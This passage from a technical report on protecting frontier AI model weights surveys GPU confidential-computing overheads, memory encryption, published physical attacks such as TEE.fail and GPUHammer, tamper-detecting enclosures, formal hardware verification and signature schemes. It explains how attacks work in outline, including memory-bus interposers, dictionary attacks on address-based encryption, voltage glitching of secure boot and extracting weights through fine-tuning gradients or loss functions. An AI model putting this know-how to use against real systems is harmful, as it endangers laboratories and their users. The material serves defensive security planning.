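| The same model, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 32 requests at once | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering, Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 1 B300 | 128 requests at once | 21% | Yin and Wang |
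| The same, with one setting changed | 1 B300 | 128 requests at once | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| Answering, Llama-3-ChatQA-8B, 2,000-token input | 1 Ascend 910A | Batch of 1 | 0.03% | Dhar and colleagues |
| Answering, GPT-Neo-125M, 50-token input | 1 Ascend 910A | Batch of 1 | 16% | Dhar and colleagues |
| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Batch size not reported | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
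| The same, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Batch size not reported | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | Batch size not reported | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

Small transfers slow down the most because each crossing between the host and the GPU adds a fixed delay. The time for a transfer is roughly that delay plus the number of bytes divided by the speed of the encrypted channel, which is about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200. At that speed, four kilobytes should take less than half a microsecond, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements imply about 31 microseconds, nearly all of it overhead. A 64-megabyte transfer has the same delay, but it is negligible beside the several milliseconds needed to move the data.

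Software that generates text makes many small crossings. Asad and Grunseid ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 in batches of eight, using vLLM, a program for serving models. For every step, which adds one token to each answer, vLLM sent the GPU about 185 separate commands. Each command took around 12 microseconds longer than usual, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The remedy is to record the whole step once and submit it as a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Larger batches also help, because they spread the same fixed delay over more answers.

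The other large loss comes from waiting. Serving software normally copies out one result while the GPU starts on the next, but with confidential computing on, the program that requested the copy has to wait for it to finish. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed on Qwen3.6-27B by turning off vLLM's attempt to do both at once. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU. The very high figures in the table are therefore mostly due to a software problem that developers are already working on.

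Encrypting the links between GPUs slows communication, and software cannot remove the slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's test of four B200s, the rate at which the GPUs combined their results fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a loss of 16 per cent, although the paper reports 10. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. The GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads a request and much less while it writes the answer, which is why encryption slows short answers much more than long ones.

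Training cannot spread the overhead in the same way because it exchanges large amounts of data at every step. A 13 per cent overhead would extend a 100-day run to 113 days. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10 to 13 per cent, but this leaves out their 8-bit result of 24 per cent. Both Blackwell studies tested no more than a single server of eight GPUs, and neither measured attestation at scale or the traffic between servers, on which frontier training depends heavily. NVIDIA advertises network encryption for Vera Rubin at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, while the protected route out of a Blackwell GPU through its host carries about a tenth of that.

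## Encrypting accelerator memory and resisting physical attack

The firewall around a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stops only software attacks. Someone who can tap the memory's wiring can read the weights, because they cross it unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want physical protection for the memory and the cores.

### Why the memory is unencrypted

One reason is speed, since any delay from decryption would recur each time the accelerator reads the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes hiding a model by scrambling its layout in GPU memory, argues that encrypting the HBM would add a prohibitive overhead to each access. Because it proposes an alternative to encryption, it may emphasize this overhead more than a neutral source would.

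The other reason is that HBM sits beside the processor inside the same package. Ordinary server memory sits on modules that plug into slots, and its signals cross the circuit board on copper tracks that anyone who opens the server can touch. *BOLT* (2025), a design for hiding which data items a program looks up, relies on this difference.

NVIDIA therefore promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as devices that eavesdrop on server memory or on the connection to the GPU, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Gu and colleagues class opening the package to probe the HBM as a sophisticated attack. They consider it difficult and risky because dense wiring and protective layers surround the memory, and the attempt would probably ruin the chip.

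An OC5 attacker can easily afford to ruin hundreds of GPUs of the same model for practice. HBM offers better protection because it loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Attackers would therefore have to open the package while the GPU was running in its rack, under its cooling plate, and they would get only the slice of the model that this GPU held. Restarting the GPU wouldn't help them, because NVIDIA's GPUs lock their memory after a reset until the firmware has wiped it.

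The GPU's identity key is more exposed because the fuses that store it keep their value without power. An attacker could take a stolen or discarded GPU to a laboratory and work on it for months. Encrypting the HBM would not prevent this. The operator would have to revoke a GPU's identity before it leaves the building, and preferably destroy the chip.

### Whether current GPUs encrypt their memory

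Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models in TEEs, reported that the H100 leaves its HBM unprotected and that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds memory encryption. Nine months later, *CloakLM* reported that both generations control access to the HBM but store the weights unencrypted.

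The later account is more convincing. The earlier study could not test a B100 because no cloud company yet offered one with confidential computing enabled. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, say the encryption engines are on the paths into and out of the GPU. They also mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but NVIDIA had used almost the same words about the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted.

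There is less evidence about Rubin. VentureBeat reports that a Rubin rack encrypts every bus, which might include the connection to the HBM, but the components it lists are GPUs, processors and NVLink. As of late 2026, public sources therefore do not show that any NVIDIA data-centre GPU encrypts its HBM, and a laboratory planning for SL5 should assume that none does until NVIDIA states otherwise.

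Some GPUs have no HBM. NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) lists 96 gigabytes of GDDR7, which manufacturers solder to the board outside the processor's package, so the argument that a sealed package protects the memory does not apply. The card supports confidential computing, but that alone does not establish that it encrypts this memory.

Academic designs are not much further ahead. Wang and colleagues found that many of the 51 accelerator TEEs in their survey lack memory encryption and so cannot withstand physical attacks. Designs that include it have significant overheads, partly because their designers reused methods designed for ordinary processors.

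### What memory encryption has to do

Full protection of memory has three parts. Confidentiality means that someone who reads the signals learns nothing about the contents. Integrity means that the chip detects when anyone alters the stored data. Freshness means that it also detects when anyone replaces the data with an old copy, which would pass an integrity check because it was once valid.

Encrypting the memory is enough to protect the weights from an attacker who can only read it. But an attacker who can also change the memory might alter the program, or the tables that record which regions the host may read, and make the chip release the weights.

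The method with the lowest overhead encrypts each block using a secret key and the block's address, so equal values at different addresses look different once encrypted. It needs no extra memory. But the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted block, so an observer can see when a value returns. If the data take only a few possible values, the observer can also build a dictionary that translates encrypted blocks back into plain ones.

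A counter for each block removes this weakness. The chip increases the counter at every write and includes it in the encryption, so the same value encrypts differently each time. To add integrity, the chip stores each block with a tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. Freshness is harder because an attacker could restore an old block together with its old tag and counter. The usual solution is an integrity tree, in which each node protects the counters of several nodes below it. The top node stays on the chip, where the attacker cannot replace it.

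The table gives the approximate overhead of a simple version for 200 gigabytes of memory, with 64-byte blocks, 8-byte counters and tags, and a tree with eight branches at each node.

| Method | What it adds | Extra storage | Extra memory traffic | Extra delay on a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-based encryption | Confidentiality, except for repeated values | None | None | About 10 nanoseconds |
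| Counters | Hides repeated values | 12.5% | One read, unless the counter is already on the chip | Almost none if the counter is on the chip, otherwise a second memory access |
| Tags | Integrity | 12.5% | 12.5% | The time to compute the checksum |
| Integrity tree | Freshness | 1.8% | Up to nine reads, usually far fewer | Several memory accesses at worst |

Together these would add about 27 per cent to the storage needed, leaving room for only 158 gigabytes of data in the 200-gigabyte memory. The cipher would add a delay of 10 nanoseconds, assuming the chip completes one of its 14 rounds per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz. This delay matters less in a GPU than in an ordinary processor, because a GPU already waits several hundred nanoseconds for its memory and does other work in the meantime.

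Weights are easier to protect than general data because they do not change while a model answers requests. A single version number for the whole model, kept on the chip, can replace the individual counters and the tree. The chip also reads weights in long runs, so one 16-byte tag could cover four kilobytes, reducing the extra storage for tags to 0.4 per cent. But the chip must then fetch all four kilobytes before checking any part of them, which is fine for weights but wasteful for small scattered reads. Wang and colleagues name mismatched block sizes as one cause of the overhead in existing designs. Training rewrites all the weights at each step, so one version number per step could still work. Intermediate results follow less regular patterns and would need something closer to the full scheme.

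### How many encryption circuits a GPU would need

The volume of data is a bigger problem than the delay. A typical hardware circuit for AES, the standard cipher, encrypts one 16-byte block per cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz it handles

16 bytes × 1.5 billion cycles per second = 24 gigabytes per second.

A Blackwell GPU moves about 8 terabytes per second to and from its HBM, so it would need 8,000 ÷ 24, or about 333, of these circuits. VentureBeat reports about 22 terabytes per second for a Rubin GPU, which would need about 917. NVIDIA's rounded specifications for an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs imply 20 terabytes per second per GPU, or about 833 circuits. Computing the tags would take more hardware.

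Hundreds of circuits per chip can work side by side, with a few next to each memory channel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the overhead, assuming about 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate one byte. At the H100's 3 terabytes per second, that makes 225 trillion operations per second, or about 11 per cent of the 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations that the chip can perform each second. The paper equates this with 11 per cent of the chip's power.

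Dedicated circuits should need less because they avoid the overhead of general-purpose arithmetic, and Petrie and Aarne note that they might speed up the work. A penalty of around a tenth would be unwelcome to a company that sells chips on performance, but hardly prohibitive. HBM encryption therefore looks like an engineering problem that no customer is demanding chipmakers solve. Like the other hardware features, the circuits have to be in the design before tape-out.

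### Recent attacks on memory

Researchers published several physical attacks on encrypted server memory in 2025. Three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A fourth attack, GPUHammer, needed only software.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment and access | Result | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 in servers | Interposer costing about $50, physical access | Redirected encrypted data and broke Intel and AMD TEEs | Out of scope |
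| WireTap | DDR4 in Intel servers | Interposer and second-hand measuring equipment, physical access | Extracted an attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 in Intel and AMD servers | Equipment costing under $1,000, physical access, control of the operating system | Extracted attestation keys and defeated GPU attestation | Out of scope |
| GPUHammer | GDDR6 on an NVIDIA A6000 | Permission to run code on the GPU | Flipped bits in a model and ruined its accuracy | Turn on error correction |

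TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for AI clusters because it works on current servers. Intel (2025) explains that the interposer only observes memory traffic, and that the researchers exploited the known weakness of address-based encryption by using data with few possible values to build a dictionary of encrypted blocks. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack recovered private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code was written to resist timing attacks. The attack worked with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding enabled, because that feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but cannot hide the signals on the wires.

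SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine on the host. With a stolen attestation key, the researchers could therefore run GPU work outside any trusted execution environment (TEE) and still pass the checks, without attacking the GPU's memory. The key could come from a machine other than the one that holds the weights, unless the laboratory accepts only devices on its own list.

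Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a physical attack that takes three minutes but also requires a compromised operating system kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that an attack takes 15 minutes and costs $1,000. Either time is short enough for a technician to carry out the attack during a routine visit. The Hacker News found no evidence that such attacks have been used outside the laboratory, and it expects software countermeasures to be expensive.

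AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the product's threat model, and Intel repeated its earlier statement to the same effect. NVIDIA lists interposers on server memory among the attacks its confidential computing should withstand, but it depends on Intel's and AMD's processors for that protection, so its confidential computing does not withstand them on the servers that TEE.fail broke.

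The interposers do not work on HBM, which has no slot to hold them. An attacker who found another way to reach the wires could still exploit the underlying weakness if a chip maker gave HBM the same address-based encryption. Even then, a dictionary attack would work poorly against the weights, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which can take far too many combinations to list. Address-based encryption might therefore protect stored weights well enough against eavesdropping, as long as the chip keeps its own keys and signing operations out of the HBM.

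GPUHammer is a Rowhammer attack, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Researchers at the University of Toronto used it to flip single bits in image-recognition models, which reduced the models' accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. The package does not stop this kind of attack because the attacker's program is already running on the GPU. The same team produced no flips in the HBM of an A100, though other researchers have produced them in HBM chips on test boards. GPUHammer is more useful for sabotage than for theft. A Weight Enclave also runs only signed code, so an attacker would first have to get a harmful program approved.

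Protecting a GPU's memory does not hide the GPU's behaviour. *BOLT* cites work showing that data in isolated high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can leak indirectly through the host, because accelerators depend on the host to manage memory and start tasks. Electromagnetic leakage is a separate threat.

### Enclosures that detect tampering

An enclosure can protect a chip that has no memory encryption, as well as the cores, where encryption is impractical. Petrie and Aarne review the options for flexHEG, a proposed system that would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators, for example under a treaty. The hardware's owner might try to cheat, so flexHEG needs an enclosure that resists someone with unlimited access to it.

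The most established method of detecting tampering is to embed a fine conductor in the enclosure's walls, in a winding pattern or a mesh. A circuit monitors the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through it. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in the response, though the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite has been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes of temperature. A battery keeps these systems running when the equipment is unplugged or in transit.

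A physically unclonable function (PUF) can work without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, here in the electrical properties of the mesh. The key does not exist while the device is off, and damage to the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. But generating the key may take seconds, while the device must respond to some attacks within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining a PUF with active sensors. An attacker might also read the key from the chip's wiring while the chip is using it, unless reaching the wiring requires breaking the mesh first.

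When tamper sensors detect an intrusion, the device has to erase its secrets. If the HBM is unencrypted, the device has to overwrite all the data in it. Overwriting 200 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes at least 25 milliseconds, and the chip needs full power and working memory controllers throughout. If the HBM is encrypted, the device only has to erase a 32-byte key, and a small battery can power that. Memory encryption would therefore make tamper detection much more useful, even if nobody ever tapped the HBM directly.

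Petrie and Aarne also consider destroying the accelerator, with a surge from large capacitors or with nanothermite, a material that burns fiercely when triggered. Enforcing a treaty might require this to stop an owner from using the chip after removing the controls. A laboratory that wants to protect its weights needs only the erasure, which also makes a false alarm much less damaging. After a false alarm, the operator reloads any model that was serving requests, and a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint.

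Good enclosures exist for small devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating for physical security under the American standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. This weakens the case for relying on an enclosure alone at SL5.

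### Cooling and repair

A cryptographic module gives off little heat, so its maker can enclose it completely. A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the 72 GPUs in a rack could produce about 86 kilowatts. All of that heat has to leave through the protected boundary.

If the barrier sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it also surrounds the plate, the coolant must pass through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a probe, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar layer. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. This avoids open pipes through the barrier but adds another heat exchanger between the chip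 and the cold water. These are only proposals, and someone would still have to build them and test them at full power.

Repair is harder to reconcile with a sealed box. Suppose that 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year. A cluster of 100,000 then needs 5,000 replacements a year, or about 14 a day. The effect on an enclosure depends on its size:

| Accelerators in one enclosure | Chance of a year without a failure | Expected failures in a year |
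|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 72 | 2.5% | 3.6 |

Manufacturers are making hardware easier to access physically. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026) reports that the rack's modular trays can be assembled and serviced up to 18 times faster than Blackwell's. Faster servicing is valuable to a cloud company, but Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody could open once they were closed.

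They suggest installing spare accelerators inside the enclosure, much as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. At the same failure rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would lose about 13 over four years, so nearly a fifth of the expensive hardware would be spares. Spares suit racks where every GPU connects through central switches. They are less suited to Google's grid-like TPU clusters, where each chip has fixed neighbours and one failure disrupts the routes around it.

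Smaller enclosures waste less when a part fails, and an attacker who opens one reaches fewer chips. A barrier around a single chip could also protect it from early in the supply chain, but it needs the chip maker's cooperation. Another company could make an enclosure built to standard tray or rack dimensions, which would probably be ready sooner.

### Guarding the rack or the room

*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, by Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, describes a system for accelerators that have no TEE. Each rack has a container that holds these accelerators and a security controller. Data inside the container can be unencrypted. The controller encrypts all data sent to other racks or to machines with their own TEEs, and it prevents customers from sharing an accelerator. Pressure and vibration sensors monitor the container, and the equipment resets if they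 detect a violation.

Only the controller is new hardware. Overhead averaged 1.5 to 5 per cent on AI, database and storage tasks. One controller could support up to an estimated 2,236 accelerators running an image-recognition model, but frontier training moves far more data between chips, so this estimate is of little use for large language models. The evaluation covered only speed and scaling, and the physical protection relies on commercial sensors. Every job also needs a processor TEE outside the container, which brings back the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. An SL5 version would have to put the hosts inside the container too.

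The largest enclosure is the room or the building. Cooling pipes and replacement parts can then enter at a few guarded points, and staff can repair the machines normally. Cloud companies already deal with interposers this way. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers the approach reasonable for most purposes but warns that brief access by an insider would be enough for an attack.

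The two-person rule and interlocking doors in Thiergart and colleagues' draft would make such access much harder. The draft adopts government rules that require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where secret material is in open storage. A three-minute interposer attack could finish before they respond, so the defence depends on keeping the intruder out or on hardware that responds automatically.

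A laboratory could combine the two approaches by fitting each rack with sensors that trigger the erasure of the machines' keys and memory. Opening a rack, for repair or theft, would then wipe the weights before anyone could reach the boards. Technicians could replace parts as they do now, and the laboratory would inspect and attest the rack before reloading the model. Someone could still plant a device during the repair, but nobody would handle a machine while it held the weights.

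## Hardware whose behaviour can be verified

Encryption and enclosures protect the weights only if the chip itself behaves as described. A forgotten test command or a circuit added at the factory could read out memory that the chip encrypts. A buyer therefore needs separate methods to check whether the design is correct, whether the manufactured chip matches it, and whether the chip is running the code it reports.

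| Question | What answers it | How far the method scales |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design correct? | Formal verification | Small blocks and, recently, whole processors of modest size |
| Does the chip match the design? | Physical scans, configurable chips, comparing chips from several makers | Small chips with published designs |
| Is it running the code it reports? | Secure boot and attestation | Code of any length on any number of chips |

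### Proving that a design keeps a secret

Engineers usually test a chip design by simulating it on many inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input. For example, a small block might contain a 256-bit key, a cipher that uses it, and a bus on which the host sends commands. The engineer wants to prove that the host can never read the key.

The key can leak even if the bus always returns zero when the host reads the key's address, which is the obvious property to prove. For example, the cipher might copy the key into a working buffer that the host can read at another address.

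A stronger property is that two copies of the block, identical except for their keys, would always put the same values on the bus at the same moment if they received the same commands. If this holds, the host learns nothing about the key.

1. After a reset, the copies are identical except for the key.
2. If the copies are identical except for the key at one clock cycle, then every possible command produces the same output from both, and they are still identical except for the key at the next cycle.

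Together the steps cover every sequence of commands, however long. A program called a solver checks the second step by turning the circuit into a logical formula and searching for a state and a command that break the rule. It does this without trying each of the roughly 10⁷⁷ keys, which would be impossible.

In the flawed design, the second step fails because starting the cipher makes the buffers differ. The engineer blocks the host's access to the buffer, adds the buffer to the places where the copies may differ, and proves that nothing from those places reaches the bus. The encrypted output has to depend on the key, so the property needs an exception for that output. Another proof can show that the circuit computes the cipher correctly, but only cryptographers can judge whether the cipher hides the key.

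Choosing which property to prove takes most of the skill. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that a tool may prove a property that is weak, misread or vacuous. For example, a rule about what happens in locked mode is vacuously true if the chip can never enter locked mode. One check is to insert faults into a correct design and see whether the properties then fail.

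A proof also covers only what its model of the hardware includes. The two-copy proof would catch a leak through the number of clock cycles an answer takes, but not through power use or radio emissions. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the verified operating-system kernel seL4, acknowledges that the kernel's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. Extending the proof to cover them requires help from chip makers. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison explains that proving the absence of timing leaks relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

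Proving that a whole GPU behaves correctly is not yet feasible, for two reasons. First, every extra bit of storage can double the number of states, so engineers have to divide a large design into parts and work out what each part may assume about the others. Second, a proof needs a written specification of what the GPU should do, including a rule for each control register, and most of those that Gu and colleagues could read on the H100 are undocumented.

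Verifying only the parts that guard keys and control memory access is more realistic, and NVIDIA may already do some of this. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's GPUs contain 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and that the security logic on these processors appears to be formally verified. However, customers cannot check any such proof because they are not allowed to see the design.

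### What AI has changed

Proofs about real systems are extremely long, and until recently experts had to write most of them. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of code. A program called Rocq checked the proof, so the researchers did not have to read it, but they still had to plan the work in detail and help design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as the paper.

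AI agents have also helped verify hardware. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a multi-core design follows its instruction set even though it executes instructions out of order, as modern server processors do. Agents wrote most of the proof scripts, and one found a mistake in how the researchers had first modelled reads from memory. The researchers kept control of the hardware design and the specifications. For one large change, they reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.

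Such a proof would not rule out flaws like Spectre and Meltdown, because they leak data through side effects of speculative execution, which an instruction set does not normally describe. RAND lists both among the vulnerabilities that vendors have struggled to patch completely.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions went from application code to the tape-out of a RISC-V processor in five weeks. AI agents wrote all of the hardware description, and software checked the proofs without human review. The processor, which went onto a shared manufacturing run, is much smaller than an accelerator, but so is a root of trust.

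People still have to decide what to prove. *AssertLLM2* (2026) describes turning specifications into formal properties as a major bottleneck that depends on expert knowledge. It also argues that existing benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does this, because they give the model a known-correct design to describe, which a real project does not have. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, similarly says that human experts often have to check the wording of the theorem in machine-checked cryptographic proofs.

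RAND's requirement to verify key components therefore looks much easier to meet than it did in 2024. The main shortage is now of people who can write a correct specification for a security chip and notice what the specification leaves out.

### From the design to the chip

A factory could still make chips that differ from the verified design. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This works well if an attacker has altered the masks, the templates that print the circuits, because the change appears on every chip, but it would probably miss a few swapped chips. If 10 chips in 100,000 are false, scanning 300 gives about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. Establishing where each chip has been since it left the factory is a separate problem, known as provenance.

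Another option is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture. Its regular structure should make it easier to inspect, and the buyer can choose among many equivalent configurations, so the factory cannot know which part of the chip will handle the key. A third option is to run the same instructions on three processors from different makers and accept the majority answer. This protects against wrong results but not against leaks, since each processor must hold the secrets it works with.

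Secure boot, in which a chip runs only firmware with a valid signature, and attestation both check code by its fingerprint. They scale well because a fingerprint is the same length for a thousand lines as for a million. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the code is the approved version, which can still have flaws. The signature check is also open to physical attack. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common method is to replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment of the check, so that the replacement wrongly passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

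All three questions are easiest to answer for a small chip with a published design. Two open projects offer designs for roots of trust. OpenTitan, which Google launched with partners in 2019, is a complete security chip. In February 2025 Google announced that Nuvoton had begun producing it, with Chromebook laptops among the first uses. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is a block that chip makers build into their data-centre processors and accelerators.

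Caliptra, which is built into the accelerator, suits SL5 better than a separate security chip, which has to communicate with the accelerator over wires that an attacker could reach. However, the accelerator around Caliptra's open design is closed, so the buyer has to trust that the chip maker copied the published design faithfully and connected it correctly.

### A security module for model weights

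Unlike a root of trust, which protects keys, RAND's sealed device would protect the weights themselves. It is based on hardware security modules (HSMs), which accept only a short list of commands, such as generating a key or signing with it, so their designers can examine every command.

RAND would permit both answering requests and fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is less safe. Answering a request needs only forward passes, which run the text through the model, and only the answer comes out. Fine-tuning also uses gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the model's error.

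To see the danger, suppose that the model is a single layer that multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by an input *x*, and that the customer wants the output to be *t*. The usual measure of error is ½‖*Wx* − *t*‖², and its gradient is

(*Wx* − *t*)*x*ᵀ.

The customer sets *t* to zero and uses the same *x* as in the composition attack, a one followed by zeros. The first column of the gradient is then the first column of *W*, so if the module returned gradients, the customer could again collect the whole matrix.

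The module could instead apply the gradients internally and never return them. But fine-tuning also needs a loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. A customer who can write any formula can define the loss as the value of a single weight and read that weight from the reported score. RAND therefore wants limits on the loss function and other settings that are tight enough that all the requests a device receives in its lifetime, combined, cannot reveal the weights. The hardware would have to enforce these limits, because RAND does not consider signed code sufficient.

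The other difficulty is size, because the two-terabyte model needs at least ten accelerators, and all of them would sit inside the sealed boundary with the links between them. Verifying this module as thoroughly as a bank's module would mean verifying the accelerators. Training takes far more chips, so RAND allows for training on an isolated network instead of inside a module. The laboratory would load the finished weights into modules there, and no other storage device could leave the isolated network.

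A designer could avoid verifying the accelerators by passing all requests and answers through a small verified gate. The gate could reject forbidden commands and block raw copies of memory, but it could not detect a few bits of the weights that a compromised accelerator had hidden in an ordinary-looking answer.

### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design contains something close to such a gate. Its guarantee processor, which is small and open-source, checks whether an accelerator's work follows agreed rules. In the strongest version, which they call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through this processor to enter the accelerator. The processor can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and decide which other accelerators receive the keys. The accelerator's own design can stay secret.

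The guarantee processor does not store the weights, so it does not have to grow with the model. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU, which is about half a per cent of the chip's capacity. They estimate that designing it would take 10 to 40 person-years, a small effort by chip industry standards.

An interlock's position matters more than its size because position determines how much traffic it must handle. On an H100, that would be about 3 terabytes per second between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 900 gigabytes per second on the NVLink connections to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second on the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network card, which companies other than Nvidia can replace and which Amazon already uses as a security boundary in its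 Nitro system. Traffic that stays among the GPUs in a server or rack would not pass through a card in that position, so the tamper-resistant enclosure would have to surround all of those GPUs.

Protecting weights is a secondary use of flexHEG. For SL5, its rules would have to cover what data may leave the accelerator, a problem that is also unsolved for RAND's module.

### Signatures that cannot be replaced

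All of these devices depend on digital signatures. When a chip starts, code in its read-only memory checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, using a public key or fingerprint stored at the factory. Designers make the code and the stored key or fingerprint permanent so that an attacker cannot replace them, but this also prevents the manufacturer from replacing them.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead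 of several years from now.

The announcement does not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it affects any accelerator. If it does cover a signature scheme used in secure boot, an attacker could eventually forge the manufacturer's signature and load firmware that every chip of that model accepts. Forged certificates could also make an imitation chip pass attestation. Neither attack would require opening a chip. A formal proof that the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature would not help, because the forged signature would pass the check.

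Companies can switch most software to new algorithms with an update, but they cannot replace an old scheme in an accelerator's read-only memory this way. The identity fixed at manufacture that Thiergart and colleagues require has the same weakness if it supports only one scheme. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) commits eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not NVIDIA, AMD or Intel, to supporting a faster migration.

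Choosing a newer signature scheme is not enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had already built HAWK into its hardware would have been left with the weakened scheme in those chips.

If the signature check can be updated, the problem moves to the permanent component that must decide which updates to accept. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring approval from several parties, with quantum-resistant signatures. This protects against one stolen key, but if every party uses the same signature scheme and that scheme is broken, an attacker can forge all the approvals.

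A safer design would require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. One of them could use SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, the well-studied algorithms used to produce digital fingerprints. OpenTitan's secure boot already supports it. The shortest standard SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older scheme, but a chip checks only a few signatures when it starts, and the firmware they protect is usually far larger.

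## CHERI processors as a basis for safer host machines

Today's systems still depend on the host to protect the weights, so a flaw in the host's software can expose them. An AI host runs millions of lines of C and C++ in its operating system, GPU driver and model-serving software. These languages let a program use any memory address it computes. If the address is wrong, the program may overwrite or reveal unrelated data, and an attacker who can trigger the mistake can often take control. Microsoft and Google trace about 70 per cent of their security problems to memory errors of this kind, according to Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*

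CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design in which the hardware checks every use of a pointer. The University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International have developed it since 2010, partly with British and American public money.

### From pointers to capabilities

A pointer tells a program where something is in memory. On an ordinary 64-bit processor, it holds only an address, so the hardware has no record of which data the program should reach through it. CHERI replaces the pointer with a 128-bit capability, which contains the address, the bounds of the memory it covers, and permissions such as reading, writing or executing. RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, sets out the rules in its draft CHERI standard.

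A capability with lower bound *b* and upper bound *t* gives access to address *A* only if *b* ≤ *A* < *t*. Software can derive a new capability from an old one, but the new bounds *b′* and *t′* must satisfy *b* ≤ *b′* and *t′* ≤ *t*, and the new permissions must be a subset of the old ones. When the machine starts, the first software receives root capabilities that cover all of memory, and all other capabilities are derived from these.

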